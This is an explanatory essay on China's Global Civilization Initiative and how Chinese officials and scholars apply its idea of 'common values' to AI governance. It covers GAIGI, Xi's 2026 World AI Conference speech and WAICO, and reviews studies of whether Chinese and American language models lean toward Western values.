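# China's Global Civilization Initiative and the Argument for Plural AI Values

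## What does the Global Civilization Initiative say?

The Global Civilization Initiative (GCI) is a Chinese foreign-policy proposal about how states with different histories and political systems should treat one another. Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of its Communist Party, announced it on 15 March 2023. He asked governments to respect the diversity of civilizations and not to impose their values on each other. The GCI is a statement of principles, not a treaty, so it is not legally binding. Chinese officials and scholars have since applied its ideas to a dispute over whose values artificial intelligence should follow, relying heavily on a few phrases from the original text.

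Xi spoke by video link at the Party's meeting with foreign political parties. The meeting drew more than 500 foreign representatives, according to ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping Wants China to Shape Other Countries' Sense of Themselves*. Most of the speech, *Join Hands on the Path Towards Modernization* (2023), was about modernization. Xi said that modernization is not "a single answer question" and that a country cannot achieve it by "copy and paste". The GCI comes near the end and takes up fewer than 200 words of the official English text.

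Much of the GCI's wording predates 2023. In a 2026 report on the initiative, written with support from the foreign ministry, the China Institute of International Studies, a Chinese think tank, traces the ideas to a speech Xi gave at UNESCO in 2014. Xi's report to the Party congress in 2022 already had the same list of values and the same hope that exchange would "transcend estrangement". In 2023 he added a name and a format that other governments could endorse.

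### The four clauses

Each clause opens with "We advocate" and goes on to what "countries need to" do.

On the diversity of civilizations, Xi asks states to treat civilizations as equals that can learn from each other. He says exchange should prevail over estrangement, mutual learning over clashes, and coexistence over "feelings of superiority".

Xi names six common values of humanity that he says all peoples aspire to: peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. He then asks states to keep an open mind about how different civilizations perceive values, to "refrain from imposing their own values or models on others", and not to stoke ideological confrontation. The "models" here are political and economic ones. This is the only place where Xi tells states what not to do, and the later argument about AI depends mainly on this passage.

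The clause on inheritance and innovation says that states should make their own histories and cultures relevant to the present and develop their "fine traditional cultures". The word "fine" implies that not all of a tradition is worth developing. Gao Xiang, president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explained a month later that tradition also contains obsolete elements, so a country must choose what to keep. Gao does not say in *Unveiling the Laws of the Rise and Fall of Civilizations* who chooses, and neither does Xi.

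The fourth proposal is exchange between peoples. Xi wants states to explore a global network for dialogue among civilizations and to widen their cultural contacts. This is the most practical of the four proposals and the least new. *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), published by China's State Council Information Office, lists more than 30 bilateral "years" of culture and tourism and about 3,000 pairs of sister cities or provinces as China's work under this heading. China is unlikely to have arranged all of these in the six months since the speech.

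### Common values and universal values

Chinese officials distinguish sharply between the "common values of humanity" and "universal values". The second phrase ordinarily means values that bind everyone in the same way, but Chinese officials often use it for Western liberal values that their advocates present as universal. The State Council Information Office writes of universal values "defined by a handful of Western countries" and says China's common values go beyond their "narrow historical limitations".

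The two lists overlap, which is puzzling. Democracy, freedom and justice would also appear on almost any liberal's list. According to ChinaFile, Robert Daly, an American China specialist, says Chinese leaders are "tying themselves in knots" to reject universal values while affirming common ones.

Universal values and common values differ in what a state commits to by endorsing them. Two governments that endorse justice as a universal value have endorsed the same thing, and each can hold the other to it. If they endorse it as a common value in the Chinese sense, each has endorsed justice as its own civilization understands it. The State Council Information Office says that different civilizations understand the nature of these values differently, and that China respects this.

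China's official theory lists six shared values but lets each country interpret them, which serves two conflicting aims. China wants to build what it calls a "community with a shared future", and a community has to share something. It also doesn't want foreign governments to judge its political system. Fixed meanings would give them a standard for doing so, while having no list would leave the community without stated common values.

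Democracy is the hardest case. A liberal who calls democracy universal usually means, at a minimum, competitive elections that the governing party can lose. A one-party state fails this test, whatever its history, and outsiders may say so. On the common-values reading, China affirms democracy but defines it in its own way. The State Council Information Office says that no single model of democracy suits every country. It says "Democracy is not Coca-Cola", with the syrup made in one country and the taste the same everywhere. It also calls democracy a "solution to real problems", which changes the test from how a country picks its rulers to what the rulers deliver. A Chinese official can therefore accept the word "democracy", reject the liberal test and describe foreign criticism as an attempt to impose a model.

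Even in the official texts, countries are not entirely free to interpret democracy as they like. Xi told the foreign parties that stoking confrontation in democracy's name violates "the spirit of democracy". The State Council Information Office calls attempts to monopolize the definition of democracy "fake democracy". Both use democracy as a standard for criticizing other countries, so Beijing must consider some interpretations of it wrong. Neither explains how to tell a legitimate local interpretation from a false one, or who speaks for a civilization when its members disagree.

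### Gao Xiang and Wang Xuedian

Two Chinese scholars have defended the GCI at length, and both define it against two Western ideas from the end of the Cold War. The first is the "clash of civilizations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's thesis that future conflicts would be between civilizations. The second is the belief that there is only one road to modernity. Its best-known version is Francis Fukuyama's "end of history", which holds that liberal democracy is the final form of government.

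Gao grants that civilizations differ but denies that difference leads to conflict. He argues from history that civilizations flourished when they borrowed from others, as along the Silk Road, and notes that Marxism itself reached China from the West. Civilizations that claim superiority and rely on force, he says, will disappear in the long run. The claim about borrowing is plausible, but the one about force is hard to test, because its defenders can always say that a surviving dominant civilization has not disappeared yet. Gao also attributes the similarities between Confucius and Plato to early contact between civilizations, but offers no evidence.

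Gao is more convincing when he argues that there is no single road to modernity. He says that China industrialized within decades under a socialist system, and that this breaks the "myth" that only the capitalist model leads to modernity. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim. It does not show that other countries could do the same, and it is weak evidence about values, because a country might modernize by its own route and still owe its citizens the same freedoms as any other country does. Gao's essay also seems inconsistent, since he writes that there is no hierarchy among civilizations and later praises the "incomparable superiority of the socialist system". He could reply that a political system is not a civilization, but the GCI's defenders usually present the two as belonging together.

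Wang Xuedian, who heads an institute of Confucian studies at Shandong University, goes further on the clash thesis. He calls it a "false proposition" in *Wang Xuedian*, a translation by the newsletter Tracking People's Daily. He says that most so-called civilizational conflicts are conflicts of interest between geopolitical blocs, and that Western powers have disguised them as ideological ones. Miguel Ángel Moratinos, who leads the UN's Alliance of Civilizations, holds a similar view but does not accuse the West. The United Nations' *The Imperative of Dialogue among Civilizations in a Changing World* quotes him as saying, "There is a clash of interests and a clash of ignorance." But if interests cause the conflicts, it is not obvious why dialogue among civilizations should settle them. Wang's answer is that talk of a clash makes mistrust worse, and that misunderstanding between civilizations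 is also part of the problem.

The most useful part of Wang's essay concerns "multiple modernities", the theory that societies can become modern in different ways, each drawing on its own traditions. Wang welcomes the theory but says that, while it establishes that there are many paths, it cannot explain how the people on them should get along. He therefore argues that the common values are needed, because without shared values diversity may turn into disorderly competition.

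He adds his own distinction between the temporal side of every civilization, which reflects its stage of economic development, and the spatial side, which comes from its geography, history and customs. In his account, the West was ahead on the temporal side after the Industrial Revolution and took this as a license to override the spatial side. Under the GCI, countries should learn from whoever is ahead while keeping their own character. Tracking People's Daily objects that people disagree deeply about which achievements count as advanced, and that in practice whoever holds power decides.

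### Companion initiatives and diplomatic record

The GCI is one of four global initiatives Xi has announced. Modern Diplomacy's *Together for Tomorrow* covers the launches of the other three. Xi presented the Global Development Initiative at the UN General Assembly in 2021. It aims to speed up the UN's 2030 development goals. It is funded, and China's State Council Information Office counts more than 1,800 projects in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026). The Global Security Initiative followed at the Boao Forum for Asia in 2022 and favors dialogue over confrontation and partnership over alliances. Xi announced the Global Governance Initiative, which concerns the reform of international institutions, in Tianjin on 1 September 2025. In its *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists sovereign equality as the first principle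 and names AI as a field that urgently needs rules.

Beijing has worked hard to get other governments to endorse the GCI. The China Institute of International Studies counts more than 100 bilateral and multilateral documents that include the initiative or its core concepts. The wording varies widely. Serbia said it was willing to help implement the GCI, and Brazil "welcomes" it. Bangladesh "appreciates" the Global Development Initiative but only "notes the importance" of the GCI. Indonesia moved from attaching importance to it in October 2023 to supporting it in November 2024. South Africa added that it believed China would respect the primary role of the UN and the African Union. Most of these statements endorse several Chinese initiatives in one sentence, often alongside trade and investment, so they are weak evidence that a government has accepted the theory of common values.

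The GCI's largest success came on 7 June 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution making 10 June the International Day for Dialogue among Civilizations. China proposed it with more than 80 co-sponsors. The resolution, *International Day for Dialogue among Civilizations* (2024), gives the diversity of civilizations a central place but does not mention the GCI. It refers instead to "the universal values" of the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it ties the defense of cultural diversity to a commitment to human rights. The text therefore only partly supports the China Institute of International Studies' claim that the resolution fully reflects the GCI's core concepts.

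The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text on Promoting Dialogue among Civilizations* records that China's delegate spoke of the "universal values of humanity" when introducing the text. So Beijing can accept the phrase when its content comes from the UN Charter. Several states joined the consensus with reservations. The American delegate noted that "civilization" has no clear meaning in international law, read it as a synonym for "cultures", and warned that no government has a monopoly over identity. Switzerland regretted that human rights appear only in the preamble, and Norway insisted that cultural diversity must not infringe on them.

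### From states to AI

Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with chosen human values. Choosing them is difficult because values can conflict. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad or stay near aging parents. A system that gives most weight to personal choice may answer differently from one that gives most weight to family duty, without either malfunctioning. Someone either chose which value should count for more or left that to the training data.

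Plural AI values is the view that AI systems should reflect several value traditions. It leaves open whether one system should adapt to many traditions or each society should build its own system.

The argument for plural AI values clearly resembles the GCI, but Xi's speech of March 2023 does not mention AI. That September, in a passage about AI, the State Council Information Office wrote that technological innovation should be "consistent with human values", but did not say whose understanding of those values it meant. Wang later listed AI among the fields where civilizations should hold a dialogue. Xi's rule against imposing values concerns what states do to each other. Applying it to AI requires the further premise that a chatbot shaped by one country's values and used in another can amount to an imposition, even when a private company built it and the users chose it freely. China set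 out its principles for governing AI seven months after the speech, in the Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI).

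## How is it connected to China's Global AI Governance Initiative?

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI) on 18 October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. It is a short list of principles for developing and regulating AI, and like the GCI, it is not binding. China presents the two as parts of one project, but their texts share only a few phrases, and most of GAIGI concerns security and access to technology. The language of civilizations became prominent in China's AI diplomacy later, most clearly in a speech Xi gave in July 2026.

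### The official link

China's foreign ministry explicitly connected GAIGI to the GCI on the day GAIGI was announced. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a spokesperson called GAIGI part of China's effort to advance the GCI, its companion initiatives on development and security, and the broader idea of a shared future for humanity.

The rest of the statement suggests that the GCI was the least important of the three initiatives to GAIGI. The spokesperson said that GAIGI covers "development, security and governance". The first two are the subjects of the Global Development Initiative and the Global Security Initiative, but civilization is not on the list. The spokesperson's summary of GAIGI's core components also leaves out the common values of humanity, although the full text includes them.

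China's diplomats classified GAIGI in much the same way. In his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, asked the secretary-general to circulate GAIGI under five General Assembly agenda items, on science and innovation, digital technology for development, information security, biological weapons, and the criminal use of digital technology. None concerns culture or dialogue among civilizations. The choice of agenda items is partly bureaucratic, so this is only modest evidence of what Beijing thought GAIGI was about.

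### What the two texts share

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The text does not mention the GCI by name, but three passages are similar to it.

| The GCI (March 2023) | GAIGI (October 2023) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom are humanity's common values | AI development should align with the same six values | GAIGI leaves out each civilization's freedom to interpret them |
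| States should not stoke ideological confrontation | States should not draw "ideological lines" to stop others from developing AI | The GCI protects political systems, GAIGI access to technology |
| States should not impose their values or models on others | International rules should respect "differences in policies and practices among countries" | Policies take the place of values |

Only the list of values matches exactly, and even this is weaker evidence than it looks. China asks countries to align "AI development" with the six values. That request concerns what people do with the technology and leaves open how an AI system itself behaves. A company could develop AI for peaceful purposes and still sell a chatbot that ranks personal choice above family duty.

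In GAIGI, the phrase about ideological lines is part of a complaint about exclusion, although it sounds like the GCI. In the next sentence, China opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" in the AI supply chain. *Trends in Global AI Governance* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, illustrates what Chinese scholars count as exclusion. It describes American export controls on advanced chips, and research and supply networks that Washington is building with its allies to leave China out. This dispute is over access to hardware, and it would exist even if all chatbots gave the same answers.

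GAIGI uses the word "civilization" only in the singular, as in "the progress of human civilization". It does not mention the diversity of civilizations or the inheritance of traditional cultures.

### What GAIGI adds

Sovereignty is the addition that matters most for AI values. China says that anyone providing AI products to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". Under this principle, a chatbot should follow the laws of the country where it is sold, such as Indonesia or China, including laws on permitted content. The GCI left open who speaks for a civilization, but GAIGI in effect gives that role to governments, since they make the laws.

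China also opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion" or for intervening in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". This is the closest GAIGI comes to the GCI's rule against imposing values, but it covers only deliberate acts. Developers may unintentionally make a model lean toward one tradition through the text they train it on. GAIGI's proposal on fairness fits that case better, because it calls for developers to avoid bias based on ethnicity, belief or nationality when they collect data and design algorithms. China does not connect this proposal with civilizations.

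China says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It wants AI technologies to be available under open-source terms, and developing countries to get more help and a larger say in making the rules. But in October 2026, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, exempting technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Beijing says most AI technology will stay freely exportable, but it can no longer object to export controls in principle.

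GAIGI's safety proposals have no parallel in the GCI. China recommends testing AI systems according to their level of risk, so that regulators can treat dangerous systems more strictly than harmless ones. It also calls for developers to make systems easier to explain and predict, and for AI to always remain "under human control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cautions in DigiChina's *Forum* that "control" has several meanings in Chinese AI policy. It can mean political control or a preference for domestic technology, as well as keeping a system from acting on its own.

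China also supports talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. The GCI proposes a network for dialogue but no comparable institution.

GAIGI is mostly about access and security. It contains eleven proposals. Two, one on discrimination and one on ethics, are entirely about values. Another starts with the six common values and moves on to terrorism and military AI. Two more are about access, and four are about security in a broad sense: sovereignty, testing, data protection and technology for controlling AI risks. The other two deal with AI's general purpose and how countries should reach decisions. Some of these proposals could be sorted differently, but the common values take up only part of one sentence.

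One could defend the link by arguing that access to AI is also a question of values, because a country that cannot build its own AI has to use someone else's. This argument is reasonable, but China does not make it in GAIGI. Its strength also depends on how a country gets its AI, since engineers who adapt a foreign open-source model without changing much keep many of its developers' choices.

### From the 2025 Action Plan to Xi's 2026 speech

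In July 2025 China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference, an annual gathering of companies and officials in Shanghai. The plan is more practical than GAIGI and covers subjects such as infrastructure, energy, data and technical standards. It refers to civilization in only one phrase, in the passage on data, where China asks for more diverse training data, less bias and protection for the diversity of human civilization. Unlike the slogans about mutual respect, this phrase concerns training data, which engineers can change.

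Chinese researchers who followed the plan's first year wrote mainly about capacity. Yao and colleagues say that AI governance has moved from principles to institutions, training and projects, and they discuss values only briefly. They say that cultures interpret and rank ethical principles differently, and that the way developers train models makes worldwide value alignment hard. Their recommendation is more specific than anything in the official texts. They want firm common limits on intolerable risks, such as losing control of highly autonomous systems, and would let countries differ on matters like privacy and how to handle job losses.

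Some in Beijing worry that such differences could go too far. *China's vision for global AI governance*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls diverse national approaches understandable but warns that global governance will fail if every country writes an "entirely separate rulebook".

Xi addressed the theme himself on 17 July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time. The third of four points in the full text of his keynote (2026) is about civilizations. He said that AI "should not erode or undermine the diversity of world civilizations" or the uniqueness of national cultures. He continued, "We must shape the values of AI with humanity's common values", and asked countries to use AI to increase understanding among civilizations.

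Xi did not name the GCI, but he plainly used its language. He mentioned diversity, common values and exchange, and left out only the inheritance of traditional culture. Not naming the GCI is a little odd, because elsewhere in the speech he named GAIGI and several other Chinese initiatives on AI.

The sentence about shaping AI's values is the best official evidence that Beijing applies the GCI's ideas to AI systems themselves. In GAIGI the six values were a standard for developing AI. In Shanghai Xi spoke of AI as having values, which is much nearer to what researchers mean by value alignment. But if the same six values shape every system, something else has to preserve the diversity he wants to protect. Under the GCI, each civilization would do this by interpreting the values in its own way, but Xi did not repeat that part. Taken alone, his sentence would also permit a single worldwide set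 of AI values, as long as it was these six.

The passage on civilizations is also the shortest of the four, and none of the promises Xi made in the speech relates to it. He offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars over five years. He also said China would set up AI application centers with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. Only one of the five specialists who commented for DigiChina, Johanna Costigan, discussed the lines on civilizations, and she doubts that Beijing would put them ahead of its political preferences. The others wrote about topics such as AI safety, open-source models and competition with the United States.

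Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which closed the event, draws most fully on the language of civilizations. In its fifteenth and last point, the chair asks countries to respect differences in "histories, cultures, social systems and forms of civilization" and calls for the "creative transformation and innovative development" of national cultures, a phrase from the GCI's clause on inheritance. By listing social systems next to civilizations, the chair gives a country's political system the same claim to respect as its culture.

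The same point recommends adapting AI to "diverse cultural scenarios". This goes further toward plural AI values than Xi did, because the technology would vary from place to place. Such adaptation could mean little more than good translation and local examples, or it could mean different answers to moral questions. More than 100 countries and international organizations sent representatives to the conference, but a chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting and does not commit them.

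### The initiative on AI agents

On the day of Xi's speech, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and other bodies proposed common rules for AI agents. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, such as ordering goods or booking travel. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) gives the proposal's official English title as the Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents. The proposal aims to let agents from different companies and countries recognize one another and work together.

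The Beijing News (2026) carries the Chinese text under the same title. The ninth of its ten sections is about an inclusive culture and diverse governance. In it, the regulator asks countries to respect each country's governance model and "value choices", and to end "one-way export". The text contains neither the word "civilization" nor the list of common values. Even so, the ninth section is closer than anything in GAIGI to the GCI's rule against imposing values, because it asks countries to respect values as well as policies.

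Most of the initiative would make agents more alike through shared technical standards and ways of proving identity. This need not conflict with the ninth section. If a Brazilian shop's agent orders parts from a Chinese supplier's agent, the two need a common format for the order but not a common view of democracy. The difficulty is with standards that are both technical and political, such as how much an agent must disclose about its user or when officials may inspect its records. The regulator asks countries to respect each other's data-protection rules but does not explain what agents should do when those rules clash.

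### WAICO

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most concrete result of this diplomacy. Governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works for safe and fair AI. The ministry's summary mentions neither civilizations nor common values, but the conference chair's statement lists respect for "the sovereignty of countries and the diversity of civilizations" among WAICO's principles.

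So the theme has a place in WAICO, but officials can leave it out when they explain the organization's purpose, while they consistently mention development. In November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, the broad group of developing countries. Cao and Sun (2026) reported his remarks for China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

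WAICO is also outside the UN, unlike the institution that China supported in GAIGI. But China still supports AI governance through the UN. The chair's statement backs both the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel on AI.

As of November 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members by the foreign ministry's count. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in July. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and 10 African states. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica followed at the end of the month, according to *More Countries Sign the Agreement* (CCTV News, 2026). These governments differ widely in religion and political system. If WAICO ever sets standards for AI's values, its members will have to agree on how much their interpretations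 of the common values may differ.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in her comment for DigiChina, describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to create such bodies, but wants a broader range of countries to join before she calls it a success. None of the eight countries that signed at the end of July belongs to the European Union or the G7. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first member to ratify it, and its foreign ministry was still describing WAICO as in preparation.

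## What is the argument against a single Western template for AI values?

Critics of a "Western template" say that AI systems and the rules for them rest on a single set of liberal values, mostly American or European. Chinese scholars were making this argument before Xi touched on it in July 2026. Zhang Dongdong, a lecturer in Marxism at Dalian Maritime University, gives one of the fullest versions in *Three Global Initiatives and a New Approach to the Global Governance of AI* (2024).

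### Zhang Dongdong's argument

Zhang Dongdong applies the Global Development Initiative, the Global Security Initiative and the GCI to AI, and finds a "deficit" in AI governance to match each. The development deficit is the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't, and the security deficit is the lack of common safety rules. By a "civilization deficit" he means that countries have no shared values on which to base the governance of AI. He doesn't present his reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

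1. AI has no values of its own, but it can follow, embody and shape the values of the people who make and use it.
2. Societies hold different values, and they weigh the individual against the group differently.
3. Western states and societies wrote the most influential ethical norms for AI and present their own values as universal. The United States also builds technology alliances around those values, partly to contain China.
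4. Norms that express the values of one group of countries are unlikely to win agreement worldwide.
5. Without values that everyone recognizes, countries cannot govern AI together effectively.

He concludes that countries should look for common ground through dialogue between civilizations and base the rules for AI on the common values of humanity.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a norm's origin does not determine who can accept it. Marxism reached China from the West, as Gao notes in his defense of the GCI, and the Party did not reject it for that reason. Zhang Dongdong would have to show that other countries object to what the Western norms require, or that they had no real say in them. He names no norm that a non-Western government has refused because of its values.

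The first two premises apply to every country that makes AI. If a chatbot built in California brings foreign values to Lagos, one built in Hangzhou may too. Zhang Dongdong wants China to help developing countries protect their own cultures, but he does not consider whether Chinese models could also affect those cultures. His argument also needs a further step to reach its conclusion, because countries might agree on shared values that differ from Xi's list of six.

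Zhang Dongdong moves between two claims that critics often conflate. One is that AI models carry Western values, so that a chatbot tends to answer a moral question as an American or a Western European would. The other is that Western values shape the laws, ethics codes and technical standards that govern AI. Either could be true without the other. A law that makes companies test their models for dangerous abilities does not determine what a chatbot says to a user deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near aging parents. And a model that learned mostly from English text might lean toward American values even if Beijing had written every rule. Governments can negotiate changes to rules, but changing a model's answers takes different data or training. Zhang's evidence is almost all about rules, and he cites no measurements of models.

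### Do AI models carry Western values?

Researchers usually test this by giving a language model a questionnaire that people in many countries have answered, then checking whose answers the model's resemble. They often use the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on a cultural map built from such surveys. The models fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Almost all the early evidence came from American models, so it could not show whether Chinese models would differ.

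*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that both Chinese and American models answered two questionnaires about values more like Americans than like Chinese people. Ten models from each country answered a 36-item moral questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. Each model answered 20 times, and its answers were compared with those of Chinese and American respondents, more than 5,000 of them for the World Values Survey. On the World Values Survey questions, the lean toward American answers was about a tenth smaller for Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, a model's origin made no clear difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only slightly. The main World Values Survey comparison left out five of the 20 models because they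 refused some questions.

"American" here mostly means liberal on personal matters. The models and the American respondents were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment. They were also more disapproving of people who claim government benefits they aren't entitled to, which is not an especially liberal view.

Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes, because companies keep their training data secret. They note that about half the text on the web is in English, and that Chinese companies may have trained models on the output of American ones. They also suspect that the standard practice of training models to avoid harm contributes, since American respondents put more weight on avoiding harm than Chinese respondents did. Chinese engineers work under rules that require their systems to uphold core socialist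 values, yet they built models that answer moral questions the way Americans do. If Haslett and colleagues are right about the causes, Zhang Dongdong's first premise needs amending, because a model's values seem to come from its training text and methods at least as much as from the society of the people who build it.

Two other studies reached similar results with a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When they asked in English and named no country, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the American scores, ahead of GPT-5. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, when asked in Chinese, came close to China's scores by their strictest standard.

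Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University in Beijing told five American and five Chinese models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, they report that the United States scored 1.99 on their measure of fit and China 0.87. The Chinese models imitated Americans even better than the American models did. This is weaker evidence about the models' own leanings, because a model may answer differently when it isn't role-playing.

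Not every study agrees. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from an online debating site. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* concludes that models reflect the culture of the country where they were made. But the comparison used only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, which makes the difference look larger. Across all the relevant statements, Alibaba's Qwen still followed the Chinese pattern, while DeepSeek was closer to the American models on hierarchy. On individualism, Qwen in Chinese and GPT-4.1 in English scored almost the same (0.13 and 0.15, on a scale from −2 to 2).

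The subject of the questions probably also matters. The earlier *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked models to describe political figures, and their answers did appear to follow their makers' worldview. A company may train its model much more carefully on politicians than on divorce.

All these numbers are less reliable than they look. Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models ten survey questions and compared the answers with data from 88 countries. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the cultural map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in the half associated with "self-expression", which means roughly that people put tolerance and personal freedom ahead of economic and physical security.

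Nguyen and Ahmad then measured how much each model's answers changed when they reran or reworded a question, and compared that change with the spread between models. In 49 of 117 cases, the change was larger than the spread. A friendlier or more combative tone in the instructions could move a model as far as the distance between some countries. On their map, GPT-4o is closer to a small Qwen model than to OpenAI's own GPT-4o-mini. These results make rankings of individual models look unreliable, though the broad Western lean still looks solid.

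People ask chatbots for advice more often than they give them questionnaires. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to advise users from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or an eldest child's move abroad. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local people's values, as estimated from the World Values Survey. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India.

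Western values alone do not explain some of the results. The advice was also 0.68 points too individualist for Germany. For Japan it was too collectivist, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated stereotype. The models were also more deferential to managers than the survey data would predict. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the two scoring models' ratings agreed only moderately, and the study often used a single survey question to represent a country's values. None of the models giving advice were Chinese.

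In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, covering 12 countries besides the United States. Asking in the local language brought Gemini slightly closer to local opinion but took the other three models further from it, Qwen most of all. Asking the models to predict how a local person would answer worked better, cutting GPT-5.4's average distance from local opinion from 0.343 to 0.270, where 0 is a perfect match. So the models have learned more about other countries' values than they normally use, and developers could build on that to reduce the models' Western lean.

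Researchers still disagree about whether models show different cultural tendencies in different languages. MIT Sloan reports that Lu and colleagues found that GPT and Baidu's ERNIE gave more group-minded answers in Chinese than in English. Sun and Wang (2025) dispute that result in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*.

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim about models fairly well. By default, the models in these studies lean toward liberal Western views on family, sex and personal choice, and those made in China usually differ little from the rest. The evidence does not show the same pattern on political questions, and the pattern may not hold for newer models.

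### Do AI rules carry Western values?

Some American politicians do want American values to prevail worldwide, as Zhang Dongdong alleges. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, quotes former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who warned that China would program AI with Chinese values and said the United States must "make sure that American values are the values of the world". Drexel agrees with much of this and wants Washington to work out what democratic AI should look like and spread it with its allies. He also praises an American-led declaration on military AI as both useful to the United States and in line with American values. Drexel's position supports what Zhang Dongdong says about alliances.

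But Drexel mainly complains that the United States is not doing this. He says Washington has been far less deliberate than Beijing about putting values into AI, and that American AI may be eroding American values, for example through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation. Sinema is the only politician he quotes on the subject. His essay is good evidence of an ambition in Washington but does little to show that the world's AI rules are already American.

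The European Union offers a stronger example than any that Zhang Dongdong gives. In an article on AI and Africa, Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, notes that African states may choose to comply with the EU's AI Act so they can sell to Europe. Nobody would force them to, but a small country that needs the market has little choice. Chatham House calls the European approach an "unwelcome imposition of values", such as individual autonomy, on societies that may put community first. The example concerns pressure that countries may face more than measured harm.

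The best evidence against the claim about rules comes from Zhang Dongdong's own article. He cites UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the UN agency's member states, from every region of the world, adopted in November 2021. By his account it was the first global agreement on AI ethics. It rests on four values:

- human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity
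- a flourishing environment
- diversity and inclusiveness
- peaceful, just and interconnected societies

Zhang Dongdong praises the recommendation for giving the world universal values and principles for AI. He uses the same Chinese adjective, *pubian*, when he accuses Western states of treating their own values as universal. He evidently doesn't object to universal values that states have agreed on at the UN, even when human rights come first on the list. But countries with very different traditions had already agreed on a set of values three years before he wrote, so the civilization deficit is smaller than he says. He could reasonably reply that they agreed only on words and that the recommendation doesn't bind anyone, but that reply would apply equally to rules based on the common values of humanity, whose meaning each civilization may decide for itself.

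Other ethics codes overlap too. Ammar Younas (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences looked at a collection of more than 100 sets of AI principles from governments and companies in places including China, Japan, Canada and the European Union. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, he finds that the same themes recur, such as fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. China also calls for fair and explainable systems in its GAIGI. Younas reads this as a sign that cultures are developing AI ethics together. But he relies on his own reading of the collection's keywords and gives no counts. The vocabulary would also be shared if Western drafters had written first and everyone else had copied them. The overlap does show that governments outside the West are willing to endorse these principles.

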